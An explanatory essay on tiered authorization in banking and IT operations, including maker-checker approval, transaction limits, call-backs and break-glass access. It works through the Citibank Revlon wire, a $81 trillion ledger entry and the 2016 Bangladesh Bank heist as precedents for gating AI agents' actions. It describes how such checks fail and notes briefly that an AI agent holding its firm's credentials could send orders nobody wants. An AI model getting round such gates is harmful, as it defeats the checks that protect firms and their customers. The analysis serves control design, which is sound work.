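# Tiered authorization in banking and IT operations as a precedent for gating AI actions

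## How tiered authorization works

Tiered authorization sorts operations by risk and requires more checks for the riskier ones. A bank may let an accounts clerk send $900 with only her password but require a second person's approval for $900,000. An IT department lets a technician replace a failed router the same afternoon but requires a team that plans to move a data centre to explain its plan to a committee.

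Tiered authorization is meant to avoid the problems of checking every operation and of checking none. Checking everything slows a firm down and makes its checkers less attentive: someone who has approved two hundred correct payments by noon is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Checking nothing saves time until one bad payment or software change costs the firm more than years of saved time were worth. In *Why Dual Approval Matters*, a short guide for Citi's business customers, Kayhan (2024) says that a firm with too few staff to check everything can choose which types and values of payment go to a second person. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who had worked in banking, writes in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020), that staff have a "compliance budget": they will put only so much effort into security routines that get in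 their way, so the firm should direct that effort to where it matters most. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he gives no measurements to support it.

Designers of AI agents cite these controls because they face the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending payments, running commands or changing files. It can propose far more actions than a person can read. Most are harmless, but a few, such as a large transfer or a deleted database, may be impossible to undo. Designers therefore put the risky ones behind an action gate, which is a check outside the agent that must pass before the action takes effect. The gate may be a spending cap, a human approver or, in some proposals, a formal proof. Banks have used such gates for decades on people, who make mistakes and are sometimes dishonest, and some of the gates' failures are well documented.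 Banks also apply them to software. *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2024) counts applications and service accounts (accounts that programs run under) among the "users" it covers. It was issued by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which American bank supervisors publish joint guidance.

### One payment, from entry to settlement

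Suppose a manufacturer owes $400,000 to a supplier of machine parts, and the supplier has just e-mailed to say that it has changed banks.

Before anyone opens the banking software, an employee should telephone the supplier on the number in the firm's own records and ask whether the change is real. This is known as a call-back, which means confirming a request using contact details obtained independently of the request. The details must be independent because a call to the number in a forged e-mail reaches the forger. Banks also use call-backs to confirm orders with the customers who appear to have sent them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank supervisor, lists call-backs among the acceptable security procedures in *Wire Transfers* (2025), its module for bank examiners.

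When the clerk enters the payment, the software compares the amount with a transaction limit, above which the bank refuses a single operation or requires further approval. The FDIC has examiners look for dollar limits on customers and on the staff who enter and approve wires, and for restrictions on the hour of entry and the beneficiary's country. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, offers rules that combine such conditions, so a bank can block messages above a chosen value outside its business hours. Such a rule is a hard block if the user cannot override it. A soft block is a warning that the user can dismiss, such as "this amount is unusually high, continue?", and it protects only as long as people keep reading it.

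Someone can evade a cap on single payments by splitting a large sum into smaller ones. Sixty payments of $8,000 total $480,000, yet each is under a $10,000 limit. Anderson describes thieves who take over the computers of two accounts clerks and then send many four-figure payments, because the bank may check large ones more closely. A typical attack might net half a million, which takes at least fifty payments. To counter this, the bank sets a cumulative limit, also called a velocity limit, which caps the total value or number of operations over a period. Macha (2024), a payments association, lists both value and velocity in its outline of a wire policy.

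At $400,000 the payment needs a second person. Under maker-checker, a form of dual control, one person (the maker) enters an operation and another (the checker) must approve it; some banks add a third. The software holds the payment in a queue until someone from a chosen pool of checkers releases it. Kayhan recommends at least three possible approvers for each eligible transaction, so that payments can still be approved when someone is ill or on holiday. The FDIC wants the administrators who create user accounts to have no power to send money. It also wants nobody authorized to send wires to hold two sets of credentials, because that person could act as both maker and checker.

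The bank may also use step-up authentication, which requires further proof of identity only when an operation looks risky or large. The proof is typically a code from a device, in addition to the password. According to the FFIEC, banks have decided which operations qualify by considering the amount and volume of transactions, the sensitivity of the information involved, whether the transaction is irrevocable, and the likelihood and impact of fraud.

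A customer can give a genuine extra proof of identity and still authorize a theft. Between 2013 and 2015 a Glasgow gangster, Feezan Hameed, stole at least £113 million from business customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain. According to Anderson, Hameed logged on as the customer, set up a batch of payments, then phoned the victim, pretending to be the bank, and asked him to authenticate himself with a code from his own device, which released the batch. A customer who applied the call-back rule, hanging up and ringing the bank on a number he already had, would have been safe.

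The money is then sent. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, settles each payment individually, for any amount under $1 billion, and the FDIC describes the settlement as immediate, final and irrevocable. Afterward, someone reconciles the account by comparing the payments that left it with the firm's own records. The FDIC asks for independent sources, meaning reports or logs that the wire system did not produce. The comparison has to happen quickly because, according to Anderson, American companies that fail to notice a fraudulent payment by the following day usually have no redress.

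Reconciliation is a detective control, which finds an operation after it has taken effect. The other controls along the payment's path are preventive and act beforehand. How much a firm should rely on each kind depends on what it can still do after the event. Anderson contrasts cash with letters of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover another bank's loan. A cashier can easily pocket banknotes, so the branch counts them every day before the staff go home. A corrupt guarantee may be discovered only when the borrower defaults and the money is gone, so the bank concentrates on prevention and has two managers sign. A firm can detect a bad large wire the next morning, as with cash, but may still not get the money back, as with a guarantee.

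### A change to a live IT system

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, sorts changes similarly. *Change Management*, a summary of the scheme by the university Metro State, describes a standard change as one that has a defined trigger and documented, proven steps, is usually low risk, and is authorized in advance. The software company Atlassian gives as examples adding memory, replacing a failing router with an identical one, and creating a new database instance. Approval is given once for the whole class, so individual changes don't need their own.

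Metro State's scheme would class an upgrade to a bank's payment-processing software as a major change, high in both risk and impact. In June 2012 an upgrade of this general kind went wrong at NatWest and disrupted service for 6.5 million customers over several weeks. Anderson records that the bank paid a £42 million fine for the disruption. Someone must assess, schedule and authorize a major change, usually with the help of a change advisory board, a group outside the delivery team that reviews proposed changes to live systems. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, the current version of the framework, ITIL 4, allows the board to advise while a designated "change authority" decides. It also encourages firms to move authorization down to peer reviews and automated tests to maintain speed.

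An emergency change is one that cannot wait because a major incident is already under way. In Anderson's example, a cash-machine network fails at the weekend, the on-call engineer gets into the live system from home and fixes the bug, and the auditors read the logs afterwards. This is emergency access, or break-glass access, which is permission to bypass normal controls while the firm records the activity for later review. It replaces a preventive control with a detective one. Some firms limit this access further with just-in-time access, which grants elevated permission for one task and withdraws it after a short time.

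A computer can compare a payment's amount with an approval limit, but nobody can read the risk of a software change off the request form. The person who proposes the change's risk class may well be the person who wants the change to go through.

### Clark, Wilson and the illusory control

Computerized bookkeeping systems had been evolving since the 1960s when, in April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney presented a formal model of what those systems protect. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that security research had served the defence establishment's interest in secrecy and neglected integrity, which businesses need more than secrecy. They proposed to base integrity on well-formed transactions, separation of duty and an audit trail.

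A well-formed transaction is a procedure that takes the books from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, the books are valid when all the ledgers add up to zero, with debits counted as positive and credits as negative. A customer's $100 deposit, for example, adds 100 to the cash ledger and −100 to her savings account, so the total stays at zero. If the books start out balanced and staff can change them only through well-formed transactions, they stay balanced after any number of transactions in any order. An employee who wants to enrich himself therefore has to take the money from some other account, where somebody may notice the loss.

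Separation of duty governs who may run which procedure. The model grants permission in triples of a person, a procedure and a data item, so that a clerk may enter payments in the payments journal and a manager may release them from it. A list of permissions is not quite enough. The second edition of *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes an accountant who enters a large transfer today, becomes a manager tomorrow and approves it. To prevent this, the system must record who created each half-approved payment and block that person from completing the approval.

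Anderson points out two gaps in the model. The books still balance when money is paid into the wrong account, so balancing does not show that a transaction was correct. The rule on separation of duty also requires an "appropriate" policy but does not define what makes one appropriate.

His larger doubt is whether the controls exist at all beneath the user interface. The first edition of *Banking and Bookkeeping* calls the control that bookkeeping software provides "often illusory", because the double-entry features may exist only in the interface. Someone with full administrator rights can bypass it and alter two records so that the books still balance. By 2020 he was making the same complaint about separation of duty, which he said "may be just a skin in the user interface". A system administrator can create two fictitious users and have them approve each other's payments. A thief can infect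 two clerks' PCs instead of corrupting the clerks, and if the firm configures all its PCs alike, the same attack may work on both.

Banks used to authenticate telexed payment orders with codes that staff worked out by hand from secret tables. Anderson argues that having one employee compute the code and another check it doubled the risk, because two people could then forge an order.

He says "often" but supports it with cases from his career in the field, not a count. He still recommends dual control for guarantees, but he thinks that functional separation, in which different people handle different stages of a transaction, usually matters more. For example, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, a third matches the invoice to both and a fourth signs the cheque. Each of them knows something the others do not, which may not be true of two approvers looking at the same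 screen.

### Three decisions and three ways of failing

A bank or IT team that sets up tiered authorization has to decide how to classify operations, what check each class receives, and who may grant exceptions. Each of these decisions can go wrong in its own way.

Classification fails when the risky class is drawn too narrowly and a dangerous operation is treated as harmless. A bank clerk in Hastings, England, noticed that his branch's computer kept no audit record of address changes. He changed a wealthy customer's address to his own, issued a new cash card and PIN, changed the address back and took £8,600. Changing an address moves no money, and presumably nobody had considered it risky. Anderson concludes that it is not always obvious which transactions are sensitive. The four-figure payments that escape a bank's attention are another example, because each is small and the bank classified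 them without considering their total.

Exceptions are unavoidable, and they can lead to bypass, in which an operation takes effect without passing the check meant for it. The FDIC looks for written procedures for wires that exceed a customer's limit, and Macha recommends that the policy state who can approve an exception and how staff document it. Anderson describes a bank that used suspense accounts to hold transfers it could not yet match to a customer, and investigated any entry that stayed longer than three days. A clerk credited her boyfriend's account from a suspense account and created a new entry every three days to pay off the last. She took hundreds of thousands of dollars over almost two years. Bypass can also occur without an exception, as with the administrator who has two fictitious users.

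The check itself can also fail through approval without scrutiny, when the right person approves something she has not examined or does not understand. Hameed's victims did this when they read out their codes. The usual remedy is to add another approver, but how much this helps depends on whether the approvers make mistakes independently. If two approvers each miss one bad payment in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If both rely on the same misleading screen, they make a common-cause error, in which one fault misleads several approvers at once, and about one bad payment in ten still gets through however many people sign.

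## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment, 2020: three approvers and one shared error

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It sent the interest, but also almost $900 million of its own money. One person had entered the payment and two others had reviewed it, and all three misunderstood the software in the same way. The dispute over the money went to trial in federal court in New York, and Judge Jesse Furman's findings, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), give an unusually detailed public account of what each of the three saw.

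### An interest payment entered as a loan payoff

Revlon had taken out the $1.8 billion loan in 2016, and it was not due until September 2023. As administrative agent, Citibank collected payments from Revlon and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a different Revlon loan. In such an exchange, the borrower pays the departing lenders the interest that has built up, but the principal (the sum lent) carries over into the new loan instead of being repaid in cash. Citibank's system could not easily pay interest to those five alone, so Revlon agreed to pay it early to all the lenders.

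Citibank's staff made such payments in Flexcube, a loan-processing program. Furman found that the easiest "or perhaps only" way to make this one was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Flexcube would then work out and pay the interest owed to every lender. It would also pay out the principal, about $894 million, unless staff diverted it to a "wash account", an internal account for bookkeeping entries that move no cash out of the bank. A colleague would afterwards rebuild the loan in the system with a slightly smaller balance.

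Most payments in Flexcube were supposed to leave the bank, so it sent every payment out by wire unless the person entering it overrode the default. To override it, Citibank's manual required staff to put the wash account's number in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. All three people who handled the Revlon payment believed that filling in PRINCIPAL alone was enough. Furman's account of the evening does not explain why they shared this belief, though the labels may have contributed, since only one mentions principal.

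### What the maker, the checker and the approver saw

Citibank's procedure, which it called "six-eye" approval, was maker-checker with a third person added. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, and the checker, Arokia Raj, worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and handled only Citibank's business. The approver, Vincent Fratta, was a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware.

Ravi built the payment between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and filled in only the PRINCIPAL field. He e-mailed Raj that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the account Citibank used to pay lenders. Raj reviewed the entry, agreed, and wrote much the same to Fratta, who answered, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." Each reviewer had therefore read a description of the intended payment before he approved it, and the screen would have seemed to match that description to anyone who thought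 one field was enough.

As Raj released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that staff called the "stop sign". It read, in part, "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" It gave no amount. Raj meant to send the interest out of the bank, so he clicked "YES". A correct entry would presumably have produced the same warning, so it probably could not have helped him notice the mistake.

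The amount appeared later, at 6:53 p.m., when Ravi sent Raj the supporting documents. These included screenshots that listed both $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". Ravi saw nothing wrong, because he thought the principal had been "paid" to the wash account.

At about nine the next morning, Raj began a routine search for "cash breaks", which are mismatches between the previous day's credits and debits. He found several very large ones and realized that the principal had gone to the lenders. He and Fratta suspected a technical fault. Fratta sent the technology staff screenshots of the entry, with the boxes for principal "checked appropriately", and warned his team that Flexcube was not working. Ravi sent screenshots too. They knew by then that about $900 million had gone, but they still did not see the mistake, even though it was visible in the screenshots.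 Fratta learned about the other two fields later that day. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

### What a shared error does to the arithmetic

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers misses 5% of errors. If the misses are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 8,000 errors.

If each reviewer misses 5% of errors, and a fifth of those misses are common-cause errors shared by all three, then 1% of all errors get through for that reason alone. The remaining misses, 4% for each reviewer, are independent, so all three reviewers miss the same error this way in only 0.0064% of cases. The total is about 1%, some 80 times the rate if all misses were independent.

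More generally, if each of *n* reviewers misses a share *p* of errors, and a fraction *s* of those misses has a common cause, then a share of roughly *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)ⁿ gets past everyone. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term.

| Reviewers | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
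| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.006% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0003% |

A third reviewer cuts missed errors by 95% if the reviewers are independent, but by only about 13% if they share a fifth of their misses. With three reviewers, lowering the shared fraction from a fifth to a tenth would roughly halve the errors that get through. The same calculation would apply to AI checkers that share mistakes. The 5% miss rate and the shared fifth are assumptions, not measurements of Citibank's staff, and the real values could be much higher or lower. On the evening of August 11 these numbers hardly mattered, because all three people already held the same mistaken belief and the entry was bound to look right to each of them.

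### How the bank got its money back

Citibank began sending recall notices, which are only requests, at about 2:25 p.m. on August 12, some twenty hours after the wires. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2022), managers acting for about two hundred lenders returned about $385 million. Ten managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

How much money the firms returned depended partly on who acted first. At HPS, one of the ten, an analyst wrote that the firm would return the money "first thing tomorrow", but a managing director overruled him. Back-office staff at ZAIS, another of the ten, told the firm's custodians to send the principal back. They reversed the instruction after a call with other lenders and lawyers, but by then two clients' money had already been sent back.

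Citibank sued. New York law generally requires people to return money they receive by mistake, with an exception called discharge for value. A creditor may keep a mistaken payment if it settles a genuine debt, the creditor did not induce it by misrepresentation, and the creditor had no notice of the mistake. In February 2021, Judge Furman ruled that the exception covered the lenders. He considered himself bound by *Banque Worms*, a 1991 decision of New York's highest court, and said he might well have decided otherwise without it.

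The judge gave great weight to the amounts, which matched what Revlon owed to the penny because the staff had entered a full payoff. The workaround that put the principal at risk therefore also made the payment look deliberate. After the ruling, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, cut its reported profit by $323 million (Noonan, 2021, *Revlon error forces Citigroup to slash profits by $323m*, Financial Times).

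The appeals court set the judgment aside in September 2022 on two grounds. First, it held that the lenders had notice of the mistake. Investors understood Revlon to be deeply insolvent, and shares of its loan were trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, yet none of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon to ask why an insolvent company had repaid its debt in full. Second, the court held that *Banque Worms* did not apply, because the lenders had no right to the principal for another three years. By December, Citibank had reached an agreement with the holdouts (Insurance Journal, 2022), ending more than two years of litigation.

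Citibank's recovery therefore depended on the law, not on its approval procedure. The bank in *Banque Worms* had mistakenly sent nearly $2 million to repay a loan that was already due, and the recipient kept it. If Revlon's loan had been due that August and the company had been financially healthy, both grounds on which Citibank won would have been missing or much weaker. Revlon's bankruptcy filing in June 2022, while the appeal was pending, raised the stakes further. The law firm Cadwalader had pointed out after the trial that if Citibank didn't get its money back, it would in effect become a $500 million lender to Revlon.

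The bank also paid a $400 million fine, and two regulators ordered it to improve its controls. The fine can't be attributed to the Revlon payment alone, because the regulators criticized data governance, risk management and internal controls across the bank, according to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*.

### The $81 trillion entry of April 2024

Nearly four years later, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) reprints the Financial Times's account, which drew on an internal record of the event. In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four transactions, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told a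 payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was already filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not.

A second official checked the entry and approved it for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

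As with Revlon, staff were using a workaround and had to undo a default that did not suit the job. But here the figure was absurd even to someone without specialist knowledge of the software. This looks more like approval without scrutiny than a shared misunderstanding, although the Financial Times did not report what the second official's screen showed.

Citigroup played down the $81 trillion mistake. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes its reply that "a payment of this size could not actually have been executed" and that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. The first claim is easy to believe, since Lake calculates that the sum was more than one and a half times the market value of every company in the S&P 500. But that is no defence of the two people who passed the entry, because the same slip with fewer zeros would have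 produced an amount the bank could pay. In the same month, according to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*, an employee in the wealth-management business pasted an account number into the amount field and almost credited a customer with about $6 billion. The bank found that error on the next business day.

The second claim is harder to judge because the $81 trillion never reached the controls in question. Even if a limit on outgoing payments would have caught it, that limit evidently did not apply to entries in the bank's own ledger. The bank could have blocked any ledger entry larger than its total assets without stopping a legitimate one.

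In both cases a detective control caught an error that the reviewers had missed. It worked faster in 2024, but the speed probably mattered less than where the money was. Citigroup had to ask 315 lenders to return the 2020 payment, but it could reverse the 2024 entry without asking anyone because the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts.

The Financial Times also saw an internal report that counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and thirteen in 2023. A near miss is a wrong amount that the bank processes but recovers. Furman wrote that the six-eye process had "obviously failed" in the Revlon case, but that the unprecedented nature of the mistake suggested it had "generally been successful". That inference is weak because reviewers can miss many errors without a public disaster if someone else finds them in time, and banks do not have to report near misses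 to their regulators. Banks have also sent other huge wires by mistake. In Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), a lawyer who wrote a brief in the appeal says that a search of the press since 2014 turned up five others, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. The brief argued against letting recipients keep such money, so its writer had a reason to look for examples. At the trial, Citibank's witnesses said that they had never seen a mistake as large, and no witness on either side could recall a bank accidentally paying the exact amount outstanding on a loan.

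### Remedies and their limits

Some of the proposed remedies would help a bank recover a mistaken payment but would not make the mistake less likely. Furman suggested that banks tell lenders in advance exactly how much is coming and that any excess is an error. Cadwalader suggested clauses in loan agreements that require lenders to return mistaken payments. Both are cheap, and either might have spared Citibank the lawsuit.

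A bank can prevent the error by removing the workaround. The National reported that Citigroup was already moving its syndicated loans from Flexcube to another system, Loan IQ, when the Revlon payment went out. The bank's annual report for 2025, *A stronger bank, built to perform*, describes its wholesale lending as having made the change. A new system removes the problem of the three fields but may have problems of its own, and the $81 trillion entry shows that staff can end up on an obscure backup screen even when the main system is sound.

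A second remedy is to show the reviewer the net effect of a payment. If the stop sign had shown Raj that about $902 million was going to outside lenders, he could have compared that with the $7.8 million he expected. The software would have to calculate the figure from the payments it was about to send, because a summary based on the PRINCIPAL field would only have repeated the mistake. It would also have to show where the money was going, because Ravi saw the $894 million on his screenshots and assumed it had stayed in the bank. If a warning appears on every payment, reviewers soon start clicking through it, as traders do with warnings about their orders.

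With independent re-entry, a second person enters the payment from the original instruction without seeing the first person's version, and the software compares the two. This works well against typing errors and would very likely have caught the pasted account number. It might also have caught the $81 trillion, provided that the second person deleted the zeros. It would not have caught the Revlon error, because Raj would have filled in the same single field as Ravi and the software would have reported a match. A better version for such a case would have the second person enter only the total that should leave the bank, and the software would compare that figure with its own calculation.

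Citigroup has since set up a company-wide tool for vetting large, anomalous payments, according to FStech. Whether such a tool would have flagged the Revlon payment depends on how it defines an anomaly. The amount was large, but it was also exactly what a borrower pays to settle a loan. To flag it, the tool would have needed data showing that Revlon had given no notice of repayment or had not supplied the money.

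Revlon's funds for the interest, roughly $7.8 million, had arrived by 4:54 p.m., about an hour before Raj released the wires. If the software had compared the funds received with the roughly $902 million about to be sent, it would have found the mismatch regardless of what the three people believed about the fields. Raj found it the next morning when he searched for cash breaks. The remedy is to compare the amounts before the payment goes out and hold it if they don't match. But banks often have good reason to pay out money they have not just received, such as when they make a loan, so the check needs exceptions, and it would not stop a payment that someone wrongly entered as one.

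## Bangladesh Bank, 2016: fraudulent orders with valid credentials

The people who approved the Revlon payment were mistaken, but Citibank had authorized them to approve it. The orders to pay out Bangladesh Bank's money came from thieves who had broken into the central bank's computers. On February 4, 2016, they used valid credentials to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million, and the New York Fed paid $101 million. A spelling mistake led to the return of $20 million, but the other $81 million went to Manila, where most of it disappeared into casinos. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, which announced criminal charges in 2018, blames a North Korean hacking team.

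### What a valid message proves

Bangladesh Bank keeps dollars in an account at the New York Fed and sends its payment orders over Swift. Swift does not move the money itself (Kabir, 2023, *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*), so the bank that receives an order has to decide whether to carry it out. To authenticate a message, the sender's system computes a code from the text and a secret key, and the recipient's system checks the code. A correct code shows that the message came from a system holding the sender's key and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show who entered the order, whether the account holder wanted the payment, or whether someone tricked a genuine employee into sending it, as thieves did at the engineering firm Arup in 2024.

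Banks can ignore this gap as long as only trusted staff can use the terminals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the thieves used deceptive e-mails to get into Bangladesh Bank's network, and from there reached the terminals connected to Swift. They also had an operator's login details, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Daily Star as *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*. With this access, any order they sent would pass authentication. An AI agent that holds its firm's credentials can likewise send a valid order that nobody at the firm wants.

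Kabir recommends strict separation of duties for such payments, but a second approver in Dhaka would have helped only if the thieves could not also take over that person's computer. They could probably have collected a second password, since they had installed six types of malware and spent ten days on test runs. The network had no firewall, and a police forensics official told Reuters that second-hand $10 switches connected the computers to Swift.

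### Thirty-five orders, sent twice

The first order reached the New York Fed just after 9:55 a.m. on Thursday, February 4. It was nearly nine in the evening in Dhaka, and the Bangladeshi weekend began the next day. Another 34 followed over the next four hours. All 35 orders lacked the names of correspondent banks, the intermediaries through which a wire reaches its destination, so the Fed rejected them. The thieves added the names and sent all 35 again.

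This time the Fed paid five of the orders. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka. The other four sent $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million to accounts at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), each opened under a false personal name. The Fed held the remaining thirty orders, worth $850 million.

The Sri Lankan order named a "fundation" as the payee. According to another Reuters report, published in The Daily Star as *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the misspelling led both Deutsche Bank, as an intermediary, and a Sri Lankan bank to query Bangladesh Bank. Kabir writes that the Sri Lankan bank noticed first, because the sum looked too large for the country. In both accounts, a bank further down the chain questioned the order before passing the money on, and Bangladesh Bank got the money back.

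Accounts also differ on why the Fed held the other thirty. The Reuters investigation attributes this mainly to the word "Jupiter". RCBC's branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. This fits the Fed's explanation, reported in *NY Fed first rejected cyber-heist transfers, then moved $81 million* (Das and Spicer, 2016), that it stopped the orders for a sanctions review and only later thought they might be fraudulent. But a month earlier, *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* (Spicer and Finkle, 2016) cited banking sources who said that a typing error and an unusual number of payments to private recipients had raised the alarm. The sources may have been describing different stages of the same review.

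If the Jupiter explanation is right, a control meant to stop dealings with Iran prevented 89% of the theft by coincidence. It did not stop the four Manila payments, which went to the same branch, so either those orders did not contain the street's name or nobody noticed the match in time.

### Five days to stop the money

For most of the following days, at least one of the banks involved was closed or cut off.

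| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu, Feb 4 | Most staff have gone home | Fed pays five orders, then queries twelve requests at the end of the day | |
| Fri, Feb 5 | Weekend | Fed reviews the orders by hand and sends another query | $22.7 million leaves one account |
| Sat, Feb 6 | Weekend, but staff discover the fraud and try to reach the Fed | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sun, Feb 7 | Swift system still down | Weekend | Weekend |
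| Mon, Feb 8 | Bank asks RCBC late in the day to freeze the money | Open | Public holiday |
| Tue, Feb 9 | RCBC replies that $68,305 is left | Open | Nearly $58 million leaves in the morning; RCBC freezes the accounts by evening |

The Fed sent its queries to Bangladesh Bank over Swift, but the thieves had sabotaged the bank's Swift system. A call-back would have bypassed that system, but neither side had a reliable way to make one. Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*, citing an internal Bangladesh Bank document, reports that officials in Dhaka called a number from the Fed's website, reached nobody, and then sent four emails and a fax. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, a source told Reuters.

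The thieves had also interfered with the bank's detective controls. They had altered Swift's software on the bank's computers to hide the transfers, according to Swift, and the printer that recorded activity had stopped working. The FDIC's advice to reconcile wires against records from outside the wire system matters because thieves who control the system can change its logs.

RCBC officials in Manila told a Philippine Senate committee that Bangladesh Bank's requests sat unread for almost the whole day because they were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent. That delay was long enough for the money to leave. A formatting check had earlier delayed the thieves too, but only for a few hours, until they corrected their orders.

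### Signs in the orders themselves

Card companies look for unusual purchases as they happen, but two former employees told Reuters that the New York Fed usually reviewed payments the next day. The fraudulent orders differed from Bangladesh Bank's usual payments in many ways that a check before payment could have caught.

Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment orders in the eight months to January, or about 36 a month. On February 4 it appeared to send 35 in four hours, and then to send them all again. Most of the new orders were payments to individuals, which none of the earlier 285 had been. All 35 had the same formatting fault, which is odd for a customer that regularly sent orders. Some of the false names on the four Manila payments also appeared on orders that the Fed held, according to a source Das and Spicer describe as close to Bangladesh Bank.

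A rule that held any payment from this customer to an individual would have stopped all four Manila payments without delaying any of the 285 earlier orders. A daily limit on the number of orders would probably have caused few false alarms too, because the customer averaged fewer than two a day. These figures come from a source close to Bangladesh Bank, which had an interest in making the orders look suspicious. But the Fed's own query that Thursday, sent after the money had gone, mentioned that the payments "contained individuals as beneficiaries", so its staff had noticed the same sign.

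The burden of such rules depends on how many genuine orders they hold. Spicer and Finkle put the traffic at about 2,000 transactions a day. To take two illustrative rates, if rules fitted to each customer wrongly held one order in 200, the Fed would have to make ten calls a day, which seems manageable for a team of about ten. If they wrongly held one in 20, it would have to make 100, and staff might start approving orders just to clear the queue.

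Holding $101 million from Thursday to Monday would also have cost about $5,500 in interest, at 0.5% a year (the top of the Federal Reserve's target range at the time). A central bank could lose much more if a hold made it miss a debt payment, so the Fed would need someone in Dhaka who could confirm urgent orders at night.

### "Fully authenticated" or a "major lapse"

The New York Fed said in its defence that Swift had "fully authenticated" the orders under standard procedures, according to Reuters' *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). It also said that its customers and Swift were primarily responsible for preventing unauthorized transfers. Richard Dzina, a New York Fed official, told a banking conference that staff had "acted properly" and that the thieves had acquired valid credentials.

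Bangladesh Bank called the payments "a major lapse" by the Fed in an internal document quoted by Hackett (2016) in *Bangladesh Bank Says the New York Fed Had a 'Major Lapse'*. Its officials asked why the Fed had paid five of the resubmitted orders and stopped thirty. But Bangladesh Bank had left its own network badly protected, and The Daily Star reports that a Bangladeshi inquiry found that the bank, Swift and the New York Fed shared responsibility.

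The Fed's defence is accurate but incomplete. The staff followed the procedure, which did not require anyone to ask whether the customer wanted the payments. One official told Spicer and Finkle that the automated scanners worked against money laundering and sanctions violations but would not stop fraudulent transfers. The lapse therefore came more from the design of the controls than from individual carelessness.

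The Fed's security managers had also discussed, over several years, the risk that criminals might take over a foreign central bank's computers and send orders over Swift. Some called it a "fat tail risk", an unlikely event with dire consequences. They judged an attack unlikely and put their resources into other priorities, such as money laundering and sanctions. They were partly reassured that nobody had ever cracked Swift's security software, but a thief with a valid login does not need to crack it. The Fed also relied on its customers' security precautions, which it had no power to audit.

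An unlikely attack can still justify a cheap precaution. If the managers had put the chance of a $951 million theft at 1% a year, the expected loss would have been $9.5 million a year, far more than the cost of a few telephone calls a day. The Fed may have had less reason to make this calculation because it expected the customer to bear the loss. In February 2016 the Fed was in the best position to stop the payments because the thieves controlled the computers in Dhaka but not those in New York.

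### Swift's reforms

Swift responded with its Customer Security Programme, which sets mandatory controls for the systems that banks connect to the network and requires each bank to attest every year that it meets them. These controls address weaknesses like those in Dhaka, but they are still mainly meant to keep intruders away from the credentials.

Swift's payment-screening service addresses intent more directly by comparing a bank's outgoing messages with the bank's own limits and its usual pattern of payments. It can hold messages that do not fit. The screening runs on Swift's side, so a thief who controls the bank's computers does not automatically control the check. However, banks have to subscribe to the service and choose sensible rules, and a bank that has not installed a firewall may not do either.

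There is little published evidence on whether Swift's reforms worked. Banks' attestations are their own accounts of their controls. *Three years on from Bangladesh*, a 2019 Swift report, said that the typical fraudulent order had shrunk from eight figures to between $250,000 and $2 million. Smaller orders limit the loss from each one, but they also suggest that thieves had learned to stay below the amounts that attract attention. The figures describe attacks that Swift investigated and don't show how many its reforms prevented, which is hard to count.

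### The search for the money

RCBC was slow to stop the money. Philippine law also slowed the response, because the authorities could not freeze the stolen funds until someone had filed a criminal case, and casinos were exempt from the laws against money laundering. In 2019, a court found the manager of RCBC's Jupiter Street branch guilty of money laundering.

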